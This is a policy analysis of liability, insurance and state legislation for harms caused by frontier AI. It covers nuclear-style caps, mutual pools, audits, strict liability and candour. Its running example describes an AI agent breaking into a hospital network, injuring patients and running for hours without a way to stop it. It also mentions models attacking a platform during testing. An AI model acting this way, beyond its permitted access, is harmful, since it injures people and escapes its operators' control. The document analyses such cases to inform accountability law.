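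Insurers continued to retreat from covering AI in 2026. In September the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected insurers to exclude some or all uses of AI at the next round of renewals (CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by mid-November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their policies.

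These exclusions affect victims even when the developer is not the policyholder. In the hospital example, the billing company that used the agent probably had an ordinary liability policy, and its insurer might have paid some of the patients' claims. If that policy has an AI exclusion, the patients lose that source of money too.

Munich Re and several start-ups now sell separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Twenty $50 million policies would together cover 1% of a $100 billion loss. PYMNTS compares the market with cyber insurance a decade ago, when insurers removed hacking from standard policies and then built a separate market for it. Insurance for everyday AI errors may well develop the same way.

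### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Requiring developers to buy insurance would make them pay for possible accidents in advance. An insurer that expects to pay claims has good reason to find out how likely they are. It can inspect a developer's test environment, refuse cover until the developer isolates that environment from the internet, and charge careless developers more. CSIS adds that precautions which lower premiums can become industry standards, and so get cheaper for everyone.

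This can work even for a developer with limited assets. In the earlier example, a $100 billion accident had a 0.5% chance with basic care and a 0.3% chance with full care. A fair premium for complete cover would therefore be $500 million with basic care and $300 million with full care. Full care costs another $150 million but saves $200 million in premiums, so the developer chooses it even though it has only $20 billion.

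But insurance rewards care only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. If the insurer charges $400 million regardless, the developer gains nothing from taking full care. Because the insurer now pays for accidents, the developer may even take less care than it would without insurance, which economists call *moral hazard*.

In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White measured the effect of pricing insurance by risk. They studied underground fuel tanks, which can leak into water supplies. US law requires the owners of these tanks to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many states ran public funds that met this requirement for owners, at a price that did not depend on the tank's condition. Michigan ended its fund in the mid-1990s, and owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely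 to leak.

The researchers used 14 years of records on individual sites to compare Michigan with places that kept a public fund. Michigan's switch from a public fund to private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saving more than $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage. Private insurers achieved this by giving owners a financial reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked.

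The study compares two ways of insuring tanks, so it supports pricing by risk but doesn't show that insurance is better than no insurance. The conditions were also close to ideal. The savings come to about $130,000 per leak, an amount any insurer can afford, and insurers had learned from thousands of earlier leaks which tanks were risky.

### Why catastrophes are different

Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses, according to EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy questions. Suppose one underwriter puts the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim against a frontier AI developer at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 50. To cover expected claims, the first must charge $1 million a year and the second $20 million. The developer will buy the cheaper policy, so the insurer most likely to have underestimated the danger gets the business. States collect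 incident reports that could help insurers make better estimates, but officials keep those reports confidential.

Insurers also depend on claims being independent of each other. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies a $10 million policy each, and each company has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten a year and should see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the average is still ten claims a year, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, or $10 billion. Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI find cover, raised this problem with Criddle and Harris and said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

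Some losses are too large for insurers to cover. US property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital beyond what they have set aside for expected claims, ten times the hypothetical loss. But that capital also backs their policies on homes, cars and businesses, and they will risk only a small part of it on AI. An insurer that sold more cover than it could pay out would have the same weak incentive to reduce risk as a developer with limited assets.

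Insurance coverage is mostly a problem for catastrophic losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but it calls catastrophic risks "another story".

### The US nuclear scheme, layer by layer

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without a limit on their liability. It passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has extended it repeatedly, most recently to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current sums. For an accident at one large reactor, they are:

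| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | All 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same reactors, up to $7.9 million each | $0.75 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Operators buy the first layer from a single pool of private insurers. The average premium for a site with one reactor was only about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

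If damages exceed $500 million, the operators of all the reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. These payments are called *retrospective premiums* because operators owe them only after an accident. No operator owes more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, which protects its finances but slows compensation. Collecting the full amount at that rate would take nearly seven years.

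The industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. After a $100 billion accident, payment of the remaining $83.7 billion would depend on Congress, and the act does not specify a funding source.

No accident has yet drawn on the upper layers of coverage. The largest set of claims followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families soon afterward, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003. Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a comparable US accident.

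In return for the cap, reactor owners accepted liability for all damage to the public, even when a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, they must waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Owners must also buy insurance and help pay for accidents at other owners' reactors. Victims have a more certain source of compensation as a result, but they can't collect more than the cap from the industry.

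### Is the cap a subsidy?

The nuclear industry has long denied that it is subsidized. In 2002 an executive of its trade association told a Senate subcommittee that operators include the cost of their Price-Anderson cover in the price of electricity. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) that the subsidy comes from the cover operators don't have to buy. He pointed out that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

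Heyes is right about that, but the size of the subsidy is much harder to estimate. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected an error and got roughly a tenth of that. Both pairs inferred the price of the missing cover from the premiums operators paid for the cover they had. This assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster, and Heyes wrote that they do not. He called both estimates, including his own, "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed".

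In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office used another method, combining engineers' estimates of how often reactors fail with estimates of the damage. It put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. That estimate doesn't match the office's other published figures, which describe a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, an average of $15,000 a year. Still, the office found that even a $6 million premium would raise the cost of new nuclear power by only 1%.

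The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports the act, argues that it benefits the public at minimal cost to taxpayers. So far it has cost them little, since no accident has exceeded the first layer of insurance. The act can subsidize the industry and still leave victims better off than if they had to sue a bankrupt utility.

A cap also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Heyes accepted that a nuclear operator would still lose heavily from damage to its own plant and reputation, and that federal inspectors limit how much it can skimp on safety. An AI developer would face weaker restraints, because an agent that attacks a hospital leaves its developer's data centres intact, and no state AI law requires a licence or provides for inspectors.

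### Required cover with a cap

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes applying the nuclear bargain to AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, which would keep premiums down because insurers would not face claims against several policyholders over the same accident. But a customer such as the billing company would also escape liability, even if it had carelessly given the agent too much access.

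Trout addresses the worry about moral hazard by setting the cap well above what the developer could pay. Suppose the cap is $20 billion and an accident costs $100 billion. If the developer had $5 billion in assets, victims would receive $20 billion instead of $5 billion. But if it had $60 billion, the cap would reduce their compensation from $60 billion to $20 billion. The proposal therefore suits small developers much better than companies worth over $1 trillion. A cap the size of the nuclear liability cap would be about 1% of Anthropic's valuation.

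The requirement would also fail if no insurer sold the required coverage. The largest standalone AI policies cover $50 million, so a law that required $20 billion of private insurance would in effect ban frontier models, and legislators would be under great pressure to lower the figure until it had little effect.

### Pools owned by the industry

Developers could insure each other instead. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared research. They argue that lawsuits do this job badly because most end in settlements that lawyers draft, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout has a stake in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, as he discloses in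 *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

Another proposal, published by Lawfare, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company can't pay for. It is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which US insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. The responsible company would still pay first, but its rivals would have a reason to monitor it and, according to the same author's 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs, to share tools that make everyone's models safer.

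This kind of monitoring has a precedent. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. But AI developers guard their methods far more closely than power companies do, and antitrust law may limit agreements between competitors on when to release a model.

A more basic difficulty is that there are so few developers. If one of eight developers can pay only $20 billion of a $100 billion loss, each of the other seven owes $11.4 billion, while a nuclear operator owes at most $166 million per reactor. Equal shares would bankrupt a developer with $500 million in revenue, so the pool would have to charge by size, and the largest companies would pay nearly all of the shortfall.

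The pool might also be short of money when victims needed it. Nuclear operators can keep selling electricity after someone else's accident, so they can pay their contributions in instalments. After an AI catastrophe, customers might leave every developer at once, or the government might halt training across the industry.

### Bonds and a government backstop

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover losses that insurers can't. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The money is set aside before the disaster, so victims don't depend on anyone's solvency afterwards. However, investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. An AI catastrophe could also wipe out much of the value of their technology shares, so they would want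 a much higher rate. A bond also needs a precise trigger, and people may argue for years over whether a model caused an epidemic.

Only a government could cover a loss of any size. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that developers pay the state a compulsory fee based on how dangerous their models are. Surveys of experts, including some employed by the developers, would set the fee, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The money would help pay for safety research.

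The fee is the weak point, because experts could be badly wrong about an event with no precedent and companies would lobby for a low or uniform charge. A government fund with a flat fee would repeat the mistake of the public fuel-tank funds. If Congress promised to pay and charged developers nothing, they would have even less reason to be careful than they do now.

### Capped liability in return for audits

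A legislature could also reserve Trout's cap for developers that pass a yearly independent audit. The cap would make insurance easier to buy by giving the developer a known maximum loss, and the audit would give the insurer an outside check on the developer's precautions when it sets the premium.

The value of this exchange depends on what the auditor checks. With a compliance audit like the one in Illinois, a developer could promise little, pass easily and receive a liability cap worth billions. To justify the cap, the audit would have to test whether the safeguards are adequate, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor. Requiring developers to hold insurance up to the cap would add some protection, because an insurer with its own money at risk has little reason to accept a worthless audit.

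## Ways of tying liability to safety duties

Legislatures can tie a developer's safety duties before an accident to its liability afterwards in several ways, including capping liability in return for an audit. The choice could decide the Fresno hospital example, in which a developer skipped a promised test and its agent injured 60 patients. The patients could show only a 48% chance that the test would have prevented the attack.

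### Separate duties and claims

California, New York and Illinois keep liability separate from safety duties. Officials enforce the duties, and a savings clause preserves the claims victims already had. Legislators don't have to decide how careful a developer must be, because courts can do that case by case. But this approach doesn't help the Fresno patients with the 48%, and skipping the test adds only a penalty of at most $1 million to what the developer might owe.

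### A duty of reasonable care

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" against such a risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That wording sounds closer to a guarantee than "reasonable care", which is the standard used in negligence law.

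The attorney general would have enforced the duty. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer that fully followed a weak protocol could still have lost.

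The attorney general could also have sought "monetary damages", but the bill did not specify who would receive them. The committee's summary of the earlier draft refers to damages "to persons aggrieved". The Fresno patients would have had to rely on the state to sue and pass on the money, or bring their own negligence claims, which the bill preserved.

SB 1047 might also have helped with those claims. Its general duty of care would have added little, since negligence law already contains one, but the bill also imposed specific duties, such as being able to shut a model down promptly. If the agent ran for nine hours because the developer had no way to stop it, the patients could have cited that violation to invoke California's presumption of negligence.

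### A ban on unreasonably risky releases

New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban. SB 1047 contained a similar ban. Such bans address whether a company should release a product at all, a question that negligence law mostly avoids.

In the earlier example, a model earned its developer $400 million before safety costs and gave customers another $500 million of benefit. With no safety precautions, the expected harm was $1,000 million, so a court could easily call the release unreasonable. With $50 million of basic care, the expected harm fell to $500 million, well below the $850 million of benefit left after paying for that care. A court that compared only total harm and total benefit would allow the release, even though another $150 million of precautions would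 prevent $200 million of harm. A duty of care covers that case, so a legislature has good reason to include both a ban on unreasonable releases and a duty of care, as California's did.

A ban is hard to enforce in time. Under the current laws, the state may first learn about a model from the transparency report on the day of release, and without a licensing system, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge within days. SB 1047's ban also exempted models used only for training or reasonable evaluation, so it would probably not have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during a test. The duty to take precautions before training would still have applied.

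### Treating a violation as negligence

A legislature could instead provide that a developer who violates the safety statute is negligent towards anyone the violation injures. This would settle whether a promise in a developer's safety framework sets a standard of care. The Fresno patients would not need expert testimony on what a careful developer does, but they would still have to prove that the violation caused their injuries.

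Legislators could also shift that burden, so that a developer that skipped a test would have to prove that running it would have made no difference. With the 48% estimate, the developer would still narrowly win. The change would help victims most when there is no evidence either way because the test was skipped.

The main problem with this design is that laws like SB 53 let each developer write many of its own duties, which gives it a reason to keep them vague. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that its staff will miss a step if it promises one. It puts the chance of an accident at 0.5%, would pay $20 billion if it lost in court, and thinks a proven violation would raise its chance of losing from 50% to 80%. The promise then adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5% × $20 billion, or $6 million, to its expected costs, while promising the step only "as appropriate" adds nothing. The design works much better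 with duties that are the same for every developer, such as a fixed set of tests.

### Certification as evidence of care

Early versions of California's SB 813 offered legal protection to developers whose models passed a private assessment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would designate private certifiers. If a model was certified when it injured someone, its developer would have a complete defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

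The defence also protected the developer's customers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but still puts cars that use it on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

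The senator behind the bill agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) summarises the May version, in which a certificate created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Victims could overcome this presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

Such a weak presumption would have changed little, because a victim already has to prove carelessness to win a negligence case. The Fresno patients could have countered the certificate by proving that the test was skipped. A presumption that victims could defeat only with "clear and convincing" evidence would have been a much bigger obstacle.

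Supporters of the bill thought that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the arrangement's predictability, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that a developer can already cite compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights if the standard is bad. The final law is close to this view, since it makes an assessment relevant but not conclusive.

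### Immunity for publishing reports

Illinois's SB 3444 would have exchanged immunity for two published documents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and met these conditions:

- it published a safety and security protocol and adhered to it before releasing the model;
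- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Because the immunity applied only to harms this large, a careless developer could owe damages if a rogue agent killed or seriously injured 99 people but owe nothing if it killed or seriously injured 100.

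The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards. The developer had to follow it only up to release, so it would keep the immunity even if it broke a promise to monitor the model afterwards. It needed neither document if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow European safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

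If the hospital case happened in Illinois, the developer would probably lose the immunity because it skipped a promised test before release. If the developer had never promised the test, the hospital group could not recover the $1.2 billion it lost in ruined equipment without proving intent or recklessness. The patients might still be able to sue, because their 60 injuries fall below the immunity's threshold of 100.

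OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said such approaches focus on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses "small and big" use the technology (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework, Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

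Gabriel Weil told Munis the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with lawmakers on rival bills that would increase developers' liability. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said the law on highly dangerous activities typically doesn't consider the defendant's state of mind. She expected intent to be very hard to prove in an AI case.

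The critics are right about the exchange. In the earlier example, the threat of liability was enough to make a developer with $20 billion in assets take basic care. With immunity, the developer would save money by taking none, and the total cost to society would rise from $550 million to $1 billion. The bill also had no penalty for a developer that published nothing, so publishing was optional. The bill has been back in a Senate committee since May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

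### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute proposed nearly the opposite. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that any state could adopt, frontier developers would pay for catastrophic harm from their models regardless of how careful they had been. The harm must include at least one of these:

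- 100 deaths;
- 500 substantial injuries or illnesses;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count towards the threshold if they occur in one event or if a developer's models together cause them within 12 months. Each frontier developer that contributed to a model would be liable for the whole loss and could seek a share from the others. Victims could sue individually or as a class.

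The developer could not argue that the model acted on its own, behaved unexpectedly or went against its design. It could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, that its own contribution was too remote, or that the victims sued more than six years after they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The Fresno patients would no longer need to show that the skipped test mattered. The equipment damage alone passes the threshold, and the network logs show that the agent caused the injuries.

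The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. Discovery makes the burden possible to meet, but the 48% shows how missing evidence can defeat a strong case. The summary also says the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bill applies that threshold to the developer and covers models based on their capabilities. It would therefore cover a dangerous Claude model trained below the threshold if Anthropic had also trained one above it.

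The thresholds also create problems. If courts found that a chatbot with a billion users had caused 100 suicides in a year, or one per ten million users, its developer would be strictly liable, but a small company whose product killed 90 of its 1,000 users would not be. An early victim might also have to wait months to learn whether enough other people would die for strict liability to apply. Because the bill does not require insurance, victims could still collect only what the developers had.

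#### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or altered version of the model during the next five years. Suppose a nonprofit releases a capable model for free, and three years later a criminal group removes its safeguards and uses it in an attack that kills 120 people. The nonprofit might owe the victims everything it has, even though it earned nothing from that use and could not monitor the group or withdraw the model.

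Few organisations would accept that risk, so the bill could largely end open releases of frontier models by developers within reach of US courts. Researchers would lose models they can inspect, and small companies would lose a cheap alternative to the large laboratories. Users could still download foreign models whose developers would never pay a judgment.

There is still a serious argument for the clause. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should consider before publishing them what other people might foreseeably do with them. The drafting is less convincing, because the bill also has a general rule that makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm", with no five-year limit. The bill does not state that the open-weight clause replaces this rule, so victims could argue that liability continues after five years.

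#### Models that someone else modified

The bill exempts customers and smaller companies that build on a model, unless they are frontier developers of it. The institute wants to stop large laboratories from using contracts to pass their liability to businesses that cannot test the underlying model. The bill therefore voids any contract under which a customer must cover a developer's losses.

This is fair to the Fresno billing company if it bought an agent and used it as instructed. But suppose a start-up deliberately removes the safeguards that stop a model from attacking power grids, and the altered model causes a blackout. The start-up would not be liable under the bill, and the original developer could seek a contribution only from other frontier developers. Victims could still sue the start-up for negligence, but they would have little reason to if the original developer was richer and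 easier to sue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a product liability bill, has a better rule for that case. A business that makes a "material and substantial change" to an AI product would be liable as if it were the developer.

### Strict liability for what a model does on its own

Bills in Rhode Island and New York base liability on the model's conduct instead of the size of the disaster. Under the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the developer of a model above the compute threshold is liable if the model does something that would be negligence, another civil wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. As with an employer's liability for its staff, the developer is liable even if it made no mistake of its own.

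New York's bill protects only people who were not using the model, and it sets no minimum number of victims. It excludes conduct that the user, or a company that modified the model, intended or could reasonably have anticipated. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* quotes Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of that state's legislation, describing its subject as harm "that the user never intended". These bills therefore don't cover a terrorist's use of a model to make a pathogen.

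The Fresno patients have a good claim under this design, because breaking into a hospital network is a crime and the billing company didn't want it. The developer's best reply is that the billing company could have anticipated the attack, which is easier to argue if the developer has published a clear warning about the model's hacking. The rule thus rewards honest warnings, but it might leave the patients uncompensated, because a customer that ignored the warning may be unable to pay.

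TechNet (2026) objected that strict liability is normally reserved for inherently dangerous activities and that imposing it would make Rhode Island "a national outlier". TechNet overlooks how much the bills exclude. A developer escapes strict liability if it proves that the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that the model only failed at a task, without doing anything that would be wrongful if a person did it. If a diagnostic model misses a tumour that a careful doctor would also have missed, the patient has no claim under the bills.

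The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) covered only large models and certain altered versions of them. The 2026 version, under the same title, drops the compute threshold and protects users as well as bystanders. It no longer matters whether the user could have anticipated the conduct, only whether the user intended it or negligently caused it.

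The 2026 version also makes meeting the human standard an "absolute defense to liability", including under existing law, so this strict liability bill could leave some victims worse off. For example, if a driving system is as safe as a careful human driver but its developer ignored a $10,000 software fix that would have prevented a fatal crash, the victim's family might win a negligence or product defect claim under current law and lose it under the bill.

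### Would liability make developers less candid?

Opponents of tying liability more closely to safety duties fear that developers would write vaguer frameworks, look for fewer dangers and tell auditors less. There is little direct evidence from AI companies on whether this would happen, but incentives differ so much between liability designs that no single answer applies to all of them.

A developer may write a vague safety framework even without a new liability rule, as OpenAI's framework for SB 53 shows. Treating a broken promise as negligence would make the vagueness much worse. Strict liability would not have this effect, because the developer pays for the harm whatever its framework promised. SB 1047 would have made vagueness risky. It would have required protocols specific enough for an outsider to check, and a protocol worse than those of comparable developers would have counted against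 the company.

The incentive to look for dangers depends on how much a developer gains by not knowing about them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular fault. If left unrepaired, the fault has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, an expected harm of $200 million. A test for the fault costs $2 million and a complete repair costs $40 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, therefore costs $6 million on average and prevents $20 million of expected harm.

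A strictly liable developer that can pay for the accident will run the test. Under negligence, it will run the test only if it sees more than a 30% chance that a court would hold it liable for not testing (30% of $20 million is $6 million). Under an immunity like SB 3444's, it has no financial reason to test, because it is hard to call a company reckless about a fault it never discovered. Finding the fault could even hurt the developer, since releasing the model anyway might then count as reckless.

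The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the same argument about certified models, warning that businesses would avoid examining a model's dangers so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

Opponents of liability have a stronger argument when a developer finds a fault that is too expensive to repair. Releasing the model anyway may be economically reasonable, but a jury may see only that the company knew about the fault. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors in a fuel-tank fire case, after hearing about an engineer's memo that put the cost of such deaths at $2.40 per car. The judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. A safety team that remembers that case may avoid putting its worst results in writing.

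This also affects what auditors see. A developer in Illinois must give its auditor the relevant documents, but it can avoid creating them. SB 1047 limited this by requiring developers to record each safety test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Strict liability makes records of carelessness less important, but it gives developers a reason not to keep logs that connect their models to an attack. SB 1047 also addressed this by requiring developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it.

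Liability might make companies less candid, but safety duties without liability might reward paperwork. The committee expected a "check-the-box" approach, in which a certified developer does what the certifier requires and nothing more. The enacted laws have a milder form of this weakness, because people can still sue for negligence. On balance, the concern about candour is a good reason not to base liability on a company's own promises, but a weak reason to exempt the company from paying for harm.

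### Keeping safety reports out of court

A legislature could protect candour by limiting how victims can use safety documents as evidence. Courts already apply a similar rule, under which victims generally cannot prove that a developer was careless by pointing to a safeguard it added after the accident. California's supreme court does not apply that rule to strict product liability claims.

In aviation, federal law goes further and bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes from damages suits. Victims can still use the investigators' factual findings to prove what happened, but they cannot show a jury the board's view of the cause.

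NASA also runs a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. The aviation regulator does not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. The system has received well over a million reports since 1976, though nobody knows how many people would have filed without this protection. The protection covers penalties against individuals and does not shield airlines from lawsuits by victims.

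In medicine, most states keep doctors' reviews of their colleagues' work out of malpractice cases. A 2005 federal law gives similar protection to safety reports that hospitals send to approved outside organisations. Patients can still get their medical records. Patients and hospitals have repeatedly fought in court over whether a hospital can withhold a state-required incident report because it sent the report to one of these organisations.

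Applied to AI, the aviation model would protect a developer's analysis of an incident but not the facts. The Fresno patients could still obtain the network logs, the test records and the staff's messages. They would lose only the developer's report to the state, which may be a few sentences long. The current exemptions from public records laws do not keep that report out of a lawsuit, because a victim can ask the developer for the developer's copy.

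Protecting reports of near misses is a harder choice. Developers can most easily stay silent when nobody has been hurt, so protection could bring in many more reports. But an earlier near miss may be a later victim's best proof that the developer knew of the danger. A legislature could withdraw the protection if the developer did nothing about the danger within, say, 90 days. An auditor's published findings should stay admissible, since they are already public and may be the only independent account.

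The table compares the designs for a developer that cares mainly about money.

| Design | Care | Candour | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duties with a savings clause | Small penalties, plus some pressure from negligence suits | Favours vague promises | Existing claims only |
| State-enforced duty of care (SB 1047) | Strong, if the attorney general can prove a breach | Thin protocols and weak testing count against the developer | Existing claims, plus any damages the state recovers and passes on |
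| Release ban (original RAISE Act) | Stops the worst releases but can miss cheap precautions | Bad test results become evidence of a violation | None directly |
| Violation counts as negligence | Strong only if everyone has the same duties | Discourages specific promises | Carelessness is easier to prove, causation is not |
| Presumption of care (SB 813, May 2025) | Little change | Developers open up to a certifier but may choose a lenient one | Slightly harder to win |
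| Immunity for publishing (SB 3444) | Very weak for catastrophes | More documents, less reason to test | Almost none for catastrophes |
| Strict liability for catastrophes (model bill) | Strong, up to what the developer can pay | Rewards testing but not keeping logs | Easiest to win, but limited by the developer's assets |
| Strict liability for a model's own conduct (New York, Rhode Island) | Strong for rogue agents, unchanged for misuse | Rewards testing; New York's version also rewards warnings | Good for accidents, nothing new for misuse |

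## How the state laws and bills compare

California's SB 1047 contained nearly all the provisions that later state bills have used: a written safety plan, incident reports, yearly audits, a limit on risky releases, penalties tied to the cost of training a model, and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The three laws that states have enacted since its veto all require written safety plans and incident reports. Illinois also requires audits, but none of the three laws includes the limit on risky releases.

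| | Status | In force from | Safety plan | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Required | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Enacted September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Required | 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Required | 72 hours | None |
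| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted July 2026 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit a year later | Required | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | In a Senate committee | No date set | A condition of immunity | None | None |

Two other bills would require audits. Michigan's House Bill 4668, from June 2025, will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it. Illinois's *HB4705* combines audits of large frontier developers with child-protection rules for chatbots, and would let the attorney general write regulations.

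Law firms disagree about how well the enacted laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate, because a framework that covers California's ten topics also covers those in New York and Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers that already comply with California's and New York's laws to expect little new spending before the audits begin.

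The remaining differences are mostly administrative. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement of who owns them, but California does not. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it or has in the past five years, while a public company must list only holders of 50% or more. OpenAI will have to name its largest investors, but Anthropic, which went public in November, probably has no shareholder large enough to list.

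The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework and audit requirements until 2028 but set no separate date for transparency reports, so those begin in 2027. For a year, large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Developers that already have a California framework can presumably use that.

The next table compares enforcement. It also includes the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, because later amendments changed its limit on releases and its penalties.

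| | Limit on releases | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | New right for victims to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | None |
| SB 53 | None | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
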